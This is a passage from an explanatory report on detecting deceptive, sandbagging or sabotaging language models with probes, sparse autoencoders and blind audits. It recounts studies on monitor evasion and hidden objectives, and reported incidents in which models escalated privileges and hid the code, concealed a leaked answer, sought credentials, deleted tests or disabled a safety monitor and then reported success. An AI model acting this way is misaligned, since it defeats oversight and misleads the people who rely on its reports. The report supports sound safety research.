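| Answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

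At its default threshold, the general probe caught 99% of the lies about identity and none of those about hazardous knowledge. Reversing the probe's verdicts would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but a developer would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse them. The last column suggests that the activations do contain the relevant information, though it could be about something that merely accompanies the lies. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the labels for the harmful contexts.

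### Probes in a product

Google DeepMind has used probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. This is easier than detecting deception in one important way, because experts can label a request by reading it, without working out what the model believes. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mainly on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on material closer to real use. The table gives the share of attacks that each method missed.

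| Kind of attack | Plain linear probe | Probe with sliding windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Plain probes failed on long prompts because they average scores over all tokens, and these prompts ran to about 900,000 tokens, mostly of harmless code. If a 50-token request scores 10 per token and the rest scores 0, the average is about 0.0006.

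A better probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on longer prompts, because they give the probe more chances to raise one. One design that picked the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the version with windows flagged 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using a probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. This is probably the strongest case for white-box detection in practice, since a company can afford to run a probe on all its traffic. The case is much weaker when people are trying to evade detection.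 Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A larger probe for deception

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported much better results for detecting deception after using far more training data and a larger probe. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoided the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. Nearly all their training examples contradict either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that may be true or false. Some contain an honest answer followed by a false denial, and others a lie followed by a confession, so the probe couldn't succeed using only the first answer.

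Their most elaborate probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. To check an AI agent, the researchers add a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's reply and subtract one probe score from the other, which removes whatever the two cases have in common.

The researchers tested probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out another one. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when only 1% false positives were allowed. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a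 monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probes were still becoming more accurate with more training data when the researchers ran out of it.

The comparison favors the probes somewhat. The monitors could not see the agent's secret instructions, but the agent had read them, so its activations may have contained traces of them. A model that acquired a bad goal in training would have read no such instructions. A 1% false-positive rate per step also means that an honest agent would set off about one false alarm in a 100-step run, which worsens the problem that false alarms are frequent while deception is rare.

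The tests on hidden goals come closer to what Amodei wanted. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues, on which earlier probes had done badly, and trained an eighth. They asked each model whether it had a particular secret goal. Models with and without the goal can both deny having it, so the answer alone doesn't show which is lying. The probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two with gender secrets, and 63% for the one that underperformed at maths.

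A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe. The test set included only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought, so it left out the hardest cases.

The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves is more worrying for pre-release checks. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials. When the prompt described a free user, it caught 2% at the same 2% false-positive rate, which is no better than chance at that threshold. The researchers suggest that the model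 in its free-plan role may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. They conclude that probes cannot support ambitious audits before deployment until researchers understand these roles better.

### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would make better detectors than plain probes. A probe can pick up any accidental difference between the two sets of examples it is trained on. If an SAE breaks activations into meaningful features, a detector that uses only a few of them should be more likely to depend on the concept itself and so keep working in new settings.

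Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. A plain linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999. Detectors based on a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that used around 20 features fitted them well but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

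Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost useful information. A linear probe trained on activations reconstructed by an SAE had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The team could not tell whether better SAEs would fix this, or whether "harmful intent" is too loose a concept to match any small set of features.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. One feature that seemed to separate harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, so some of the linear probe's success was due to the SAEs.

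The result hurt confidence in SAEs because it agreed with several others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that adding SAE-based probes to a collection of simpler ones did not consistently improve it, and that simple methods could also find faults in datasets. The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Later results on deception were slightly more favorable. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features did about as well as ordinary activations. But SAEs are expensive to train, so they need to do better than that to be worth using as detectors.

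All of these tests gave the plain probe labelled examples of the problem, so they don't settle how useful SAEs are for finding problems that nobody has labelled.

### How much one probe can cover

A developer can run hundreds of probes for little money, so it matters less that each detects only one problem, as long as someone has thought of that problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend using many specialized probes. The best single probe they found for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Developers have to choose in advance, so 0.108 is an upper bound, but experiments on synthetic data suggest they could reach it if they knew which kind of deception to expect.

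Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that one probe can cover more than this if its training data is varied enough. Using a general question about unrequested actions, their probe detected sabotage that nobody had described to it. But a probe for false statements will miss a model that misleads people with true ones. It will also miss the model that gives retired people worse financial advice, if that model represents the advice as sound.

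Asking broader questions helps only up to a point. On the second set of agent tasks, where the runs were long, the general question produced too many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask about a "hidden side task" instead, which gave the probe more information about what to look for.

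## Finding a problem nobody has named: blind audits of models with planted faults

A probe is useful once somebody has thought of the problem. Blind audits test whether investigators can find a problem that nobody has described to them. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group (people, AI agents or both) investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can calculate what share of the faults the investigators found, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. Blind audits are therefore the closest thing to a direct test of Amodei's claim.

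### A model with a secret objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it.

The objective involved reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and a model in training can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of giving good answers. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the test model, it was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught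 the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The chocolate was only a symptom. To win, a team had to discover that the model was trying to please reward models by exploiting their flaws. Three of the four teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger test of auditing methods.

That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the teams read the objective from the model's internals. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Searching training data is neither a black-box nor a white-box method. Developers can fairly use it, since they have the data, but it works only when identifiable documents explain the fault. If a model became deceptive because deception happened to earn good scores, there might be no such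 documents.

### AI agents as auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same point repeatedly, so in July 2025 Anthropic tried using agents instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that attempted the same audit using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on its early ideas, as people also do.

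Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time with four runs (1 − 0.87⁴) and about 75% of the time with ten. So unless Anthropic pooled only a few runs, the investigators probably tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling step failed to pick out some correct answers from the wrong ones.

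A different agent, which Anthropic had built for its assessment of the Claude 4 models, held hundreds of conversations with each test model and looked for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours without being told what to look for, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

Anthropic says interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the hidden-objective game. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for those documents. Anthropic also used this game to both develop and score the investigator, so its scores of 13% and 42% may not carry over to other models.

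### One successful audit, from clue to cause

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent the same kind of test model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and in some runs withheld the training data. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original experiment. Its newest tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. The researchers had trained the NLA on generic text, without the documents about the Oxford study.

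In a typical successful run, the agent chatted with the model until it noticed something odd, such as a recipe with chocolate in it. At this point, the oddity could have many explanations. For example, the model's training data might have contained a lot of dessert blogs.

The agent then used the NLA to read the activations across the whole reply. Some descriptions called the behaviour a case of "known reward model biases", or something similar. They appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn, before it had written any of the recipe. This gave the agent a much better explanation than a taste for chocolate. The model had connected the recipe with a list of flaws it expected a reward model to have, which could also explain its other odd habits.

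Finally, the agent submitted a report naming the root cause and the resulting behaviours, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded it. The agent won only if its report established that the audited model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of strange habits was not enough.

The researchers could confirm the cause because they knew what the model had learned. An auditor of an ordinary model would need another way to check, such as searching the pretraining data, the huge body of text that a model learns from first. In this case, agents with access to that data often searched it for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately. A developer with a lead from an NLA could do the same.

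Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs when they had NLAs, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. This is probably the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can reveal a hidden motive that investigators would otherwise miss. Most runs still failed, but a developer could repeat the audit. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 92% at a 12% success rate, and at most 46% at 3%. The developer would then have to work out which of the 20 reports, perhaps two or three, were right.

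The experiment also favoured the NLA in a few ways. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual biases but never reward models, so an auditor without that earlier work might have to train several NLAs. The researchers also extended an older grading scheme to credit evidence from a model's internals. That seems fair, because the older scheme had undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparisons with the 2025 results unreliable.

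NLAs helped agents connect a habit they had already found to its cause, but didn't help them find noticeably more of the model's odd habits. Searching the pretraining data alone worked so well that NLAs added nothing. SAEs, which the researchers had also trained on generic text, didn't reliably help, whether or not agents had training data. The SAEs had features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

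### Black-box against white-box tools on 56 models

One test model can't show how well a tool finds other faults, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made the four versions by varying two steps of training. They planted a behaviour by training the model either on chats in which an assistant showed it or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either good examples alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

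An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Whichever set it had, it could chat with the model and write the model's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and used a helper model to write many different openings. Two other black-box tools also beat every white-box tool. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%), and the other fixed the opening words of the model's reply and had it continue (51.6%). All three depended on the helper model. When the agent had to write the inputs itself,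 it did no better than with chat alone.

The five white-box tools were much less useful. One steered the model towards honesty, which reduced the success rate to 22.3% because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Judging from the published averages, the agent succeeded in 38% to 39% of runs with the other four, about three percentage points better than with chat. The strongest of these were a second kind of steering and the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

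Some of the black-box tools' lead probably came from how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may well produce another when asked to continue a text, and a natural fault would not normally come with such documents. On the models that had learned from chats and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent's results worse.

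The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the models had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, so a company that had tested its tools only on the easier models would have thought they worked.

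One set of models was planted with scepticism of AI regulation, which they showed only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents with the weaker protection, an agent using only chat identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

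Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent found this with the help of a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, without useful evidence from any white-box tool.

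Like the example of a model that gives retired people worse financial advice, this fault depends on who the user is. Most of the white-box tools used the model's activations on 50 generic prompts. If none of these prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may have contained little sign of the favouritism. The black-box tool got the model to generate a situation involving such a researcher.

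Supporters of interpretability can reply that the agent used its tools poorly. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to get better at using the evidence they find. But better agents should also get more out of black-box tools, so it is unclear which approach would gain more.

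This comparison did not include NLAs, which did better than black-box methods in the hidden-objective game. The two results are compatible because Sheshadri and colleagues asked what a model does, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked why. Interpretability seems to help more with finding out why. That is useful for repairing a model, and it could matter a great deal when a model's motive is more dangerous than anything it has done so far. But finding a problem usually begins with noticing something wrong, so this advantage gives only limited support to the claim that interpretability will find most problems.

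### Telling faulty models from healthy ones

All 56 models in the AuditBench comparison had a planted fault, and the agent knew it was looking for one. It could also make nine wrong guesses and still get full credit. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider that nothing serious may be wrong with it, so an audit that flags every model would be of little use.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a blind audit of five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the experiment, with contributors from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes.

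The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They thought all three harmless models were probably sandbagging, and the only model they concluded was fit to deploy was one of the two sandbaggers. The rules required at least 90% confidence to count a sandbagger as caught, which probably led the investigators to exaggerate their confidence, but this doesn't explain why they trusted the wrong model.

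One harmless model was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators could compare it with the original, which served as a trusted model, yet they gave the copy a 95% chance of sandbagging. They expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they found the copy's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

The probes pointed to the sandbagger that the team had trusted. Its deception scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the investigators didn't rely on this evidence, because the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models and nobody could be sure what the probes had learned to detect. Given what the investigators knew, their caution was reasonable. White-box methods can therefore fail in practice even when they pick up the right signal, if investigators can't reliably tell it from a false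 alarm.

In a second round, the investigators had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether its overall score jumped, as it should if the model had been hiding its ability. This exposed the sandbagger they had previously trusted. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger and still suspected two of the harmless models, so they classified only two of the five models correctly. They had run out of time to try the method on the one test where the other sandbagger underperformed. Taylor and colleagues tried it later, and the model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

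Training was the most useful method in this audit, although it sometimes improved the scores of harmless models too. Its success is weak evidence for interpretability, because training changes a model's weights without requiring anyone to understand them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported a much better result. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent put the models through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results.

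He identified all five models correctly, using only what they wrote and did. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company at over 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then reported that the service was fixed.

The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs without Bowman's help. It correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but thousands of other transcripts obscured them when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

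The sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, which is probably the main reason this audit went so much better than the sandbagging audit. Treutlein and colleagues say that sabotage would be much harder to detect if it looked like honest mistakes. But judging by this audit, black-box testing would probably catch a current model that often sabotaged its developer's work openly.

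Blind auditors can also get hints from their instructions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), auditors read a model's answers to a set of questions and decide whether it has a hidden behaviour. Their instructions include the hint that a model with a planted fault tends to name the same specific behaviour repeatedly. This hint is sensible for auditing planted faults, but nobody knows whether it would work for a fault that arose naturally.

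### The results side by side

The table brings the main audits together. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Models | Planted faults | Best recall | Best black-box recall | Best white-box recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 1 | Secret objective | 3 of 4 teams | – | – |
| Anthropic, investigator agents | 1 | The same objective | 42% of pooled attempts | – | – |
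| Anthropic, conversation agent | Several test models | 10 behaviours | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | – |
| Taylor and colleagues | 5, of which 3 harmless | Sandbagging | 1 of 2, with 2 false alarms | 1 of 2, with 3 false alarms | 1 of 2, from probes the team did not trust |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 5, of which 2 harmless | Open sabotage | 3 of 3, with no false alarms | 3 of 3, with no false alarms | – |
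| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 14 behaviours | 58.0% of runs | 58.0% of runs | Below 51.6% of runs |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, no training data | 1 | The same secret objective | 12% to 15% of runs | Under 3% of runs | 12% to 15% of runs |

The percentages from the hidden-objective game give the chance of finding one particular fault, not the share of many faults that a method finds. The 58.0% combines the two. An agent that finds one fault in all 16 runs and another in none averages 50%, as does an agent that finds each fault in 8 of 16 runs. With enough repeated audits, the second agent would almost certainly find both faults, while the first would still miss one.

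If "most" means more than half, black-box methods have found most of the planted faults several times, but no white-box tool has done so across a varied set of faults. The evidence is thin. Apart from the AuditBench comparison, each experiment used at most a few dozen faults and usually far fewer. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models across two games are too few to estimate detection rates.

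### How realistic are planted faults?

The main objection to all these results is that planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a small set of additional weights for a single purpose. They cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. In that work, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after training identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model.

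Testing on planted faults could make white-box tools look better than they are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) applies two interpretability tools to the activations of models with planted faults, and also to the difference between those activations and the original model's. The difference isolates the fault fairly well if the model has learned almost nothing else since. A company can also compare its finished model with an earlier version, but that difference will include thousands of other things the model has learned.

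Test models have also had less training to look harmless than commercial models, which are extensively trained with rewards for good behaviour. If a bad goal survived that training, the training might already have removed the behaviour that would have revealed it. The AuditBench comparison gives this worry some support, because the average success rate across all tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest type had stronger training against confession, but it had also learned its behaviour in a different way, so the fall is not entirely due to concealment.

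Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Natural faults often appear without any training to hide them, as when a ChatGPT update made the chatbot flatter its users. In the AuditBench comparison, the agent reliably found flattery through chat alone. Taylor and colleagues add that they trained their models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that started sandbagging for its own reasons might have to plan it in its written reasoning, where an investigator could read the plan. But they also note that such a model might adapt to attempts to expose it, which theirs could not.

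Treutlein and colleagues found another way that artificial conditions made an audit harder. Their two harmless models misbehaved more often than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have been obvious from their automated scores. A serious fault in a well-behaved commercial model might be similarly obvious, but only if the fault appeared during the audit.

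Researchers also have to think of a fault before they can plant it, and they tend to choose problems that already worry them, such as flattery, sabotage and cheating on tests. Auditing agents are trained on much of the same literature, so some of their correct guesses may come from familiarity with what researchers like to plant. This problem will get worse as new models train on papers describing these experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could avoid it for one game by choosing an agent that hadn't been trained on descriptions of that game, but later agents probably will have been. None of these audits shows how well the methods would find a kind of problem that no researcher had imagined.

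Anthropic defends planted faults by arguing that researchers need to know what is wrong with a model to measure how much an audit finds. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future frontier model. This is sensible, but it can't show whether any of these models resembles a future frontier model.

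On balance, the failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. If a tool misses simple faults planted by narrow training, there is little reason to expect it to find subtle ones that developed during ordinary training. Finding the planted faults is a necessary test, but a tool that passes it might have a very different success rate on a real model. Failures are less informative when researchers trained the model to conceal its faults, since those could be harder to find than anything in a current commercial model.

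*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Its alternative is to test explanations of models' natural behaviour. A tool is judged by whether it helps an agent predict how a change to the prompt would affect a model's answer. Researchers can check the prediction by making the change, so they don't need to plant a fault. But an auditor still has to choose which changes to try.

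## What interpretability has found, and missed, in frontier models

Most published findings from developers' audits of commercial models appear in system cards, the technical reports that developers release with new models. Researchers can't score these audits the way they score audits of planted faults, but they can ask how the developer checked each finding, whether a careful reader of the transcript would have found it anyway, and whether it changed the model's training or release.

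Anthropic has published white-box results on its own models since at least September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card that devoted 26 pages to them. One worry was that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers therefore weakened its internal representation of being tested and ran the tests again, and they later did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. The effect seems to have been small, and Anthropic released both models. Its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a modest rise in some kinds of misbehaviour and calls this in line with previous models.

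Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) during the audit of Opus 4.6. The NLAs' descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Because these were case studies, they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic tried to measure the frequency in Mythos Preview.

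### Searching training transcripts for bad signs

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. While training it, the company used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to search training transcripts on a large scale for the first time.

The researchers listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress. For each concept they built pairs of texts that differed mainly in whether the concept was present, and used the pairs to find matching features. They added some features that had stood out in earlier investigations. They then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the top 1% of a reference set.

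If the training transcripts resembled the reference set, applying 20 features to 100,000 transcripts at a threshold like this could produce up to 20,000 flags. Anthropic therefore had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People read the most worrying of the rest.

In one transcript found this way, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for clues to how its task would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run commands directly. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered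 doing this.

The third case is the most interesting because the solution was valid and looks harmless. Anthropic worried that rewarding the solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents internally as moral, and that this could spread to other situations. A monitor that read only the text would have had less reason to flag this transcript.

In the other two cases, the suspicious commands appeared in the transcript, so a language model reading the text might have flagged them too. Anthropic does not report comparing its method with such a reader. It also gives no recall or false-positive rate, and describes only a few of the many examples it says it found. But the company sometimes fixed training problems that the features had exposed, so white-box monitoring did change how a frontier model was trained. Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the model for the feature activations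 themselves, which Amodei had advised against.

### Investigating misconduct after the event

Anthropic also used white-box methods to examine misconduct it already knew about. Several cases came from its staff's sessions with early versions of Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

In one session, the model had to edit files but lacked permission. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. A busy reviewer might have accepted this plausible reason, but the NLA text described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the same point.

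In a second session, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

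The model's internals gave useful evidence about intent in both sessions, but they were not needed to detect the problem in either. In the first, the model had called its plan "sneaky". In the second, it had written that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read its reasoning could have caught it. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

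Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* took the internal evidence to mean that the model knew exactly what it was doing. Anthropic was more cautious about another session, in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks were active, and the NLA text described the attempt as risky. Anthropic concluded that the model may have represented its actions as unsafe, but that neither tool gave clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

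The two tools can also give quite different impressions of the same behavior. When a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model agreed that the block was right, then left a place for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the NLA text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the features tracked the model getting round a check, which the model didn't regard as wrong. That fits the output of both tools, but an auditor with only the SAE would probably have concluded that the model was acting in bad faith.

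In a steering experiment, Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before the action, and had the model continue from there. Surprisingly, strengthening directions for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher readings for positive emotions, which supports the steering result. Reading transcripts alone would probably not have revealed this pattern.

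The same experiments make simple alarms look less reliable. In the credential case, weakening a feature for unsafe code stopped the model from searching for credentials, because the idea no longer came up. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model treated the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more misbehaviour and a large one produced less. A high reading on such a feature could therefore come just before either a violation or a refusal.

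Anthropic was less successful at explaining where the misbehaviour came from. It compared the finished model with the version trained only on the initial mass of text, and found that cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most during later training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers couldn't trace these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of a single feature often changed during training. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands that had appeared in the misbehaviour, which doesn't require interpretability.

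White-box methods were also part of the check closest to Amodei's idea of an examination before deployment. Because of the model's abilities, Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff on 24 February. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of this part of the system card, a team that included interpretability researchers worked on about 12 lines of assessment at once. The team found no sign of coherent bad goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours. Because the review was so short, it is limited evidence of what the tools could find with more time.

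### Unspoken awareness of tests

White-box methods have contributed most to detecting what a model believes about its situation, because those beliefs may never appear in its output. Anthropic removed automated audits that openly mentioned testing, then applied the NLA to the marker that opens each of the model's turns in the remaining audits. The company found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The other 7.6% showed awareness, which the model's output usually did not mention.

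One simulated user of an illegal online marketplace asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test. The NLA text at the start of the model's turns described a safety evaluation.

False readings could produce numbers like these, so Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of ordinary work in Claude Code. It found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. This is a good control, though Anthropic concedes that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false readings. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA, so the 7.6% is best treated as a rough estimate. The evidence is stronger for the individual transcripts that both methods flagged.

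The NLA also found unspoken reasoning about grading in some training transcripts. In one, the model had to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate steps in an application). It used macros anyway, and added a line at the top of its script that set a variable called No_macro_used to true, which had no effect. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the NLA text described the line as a signal to possible checkers.

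In another transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of a possible grader appeared on about 10% of tokens. The SAE had no corresponding feature, and Anthropic suspects it may have been too small to learn one. An auditor who relied on the SAE alone would have missed the reasoning about a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether such reasoning affected the model's behavior in either transcript.

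The researchers looked in the audits for effects of unspoken awareness on the model's behaviour. Scenarios about shutting the model down, for example, produced especially high rates of this awareness, yet the model's alignment scores on them were not obviously different from its scores on other scenarios. That comparison is weak, since the scenarios differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of awareness on behaviour, the researchers had to change the awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

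### Suppressing the signal "this is a test"

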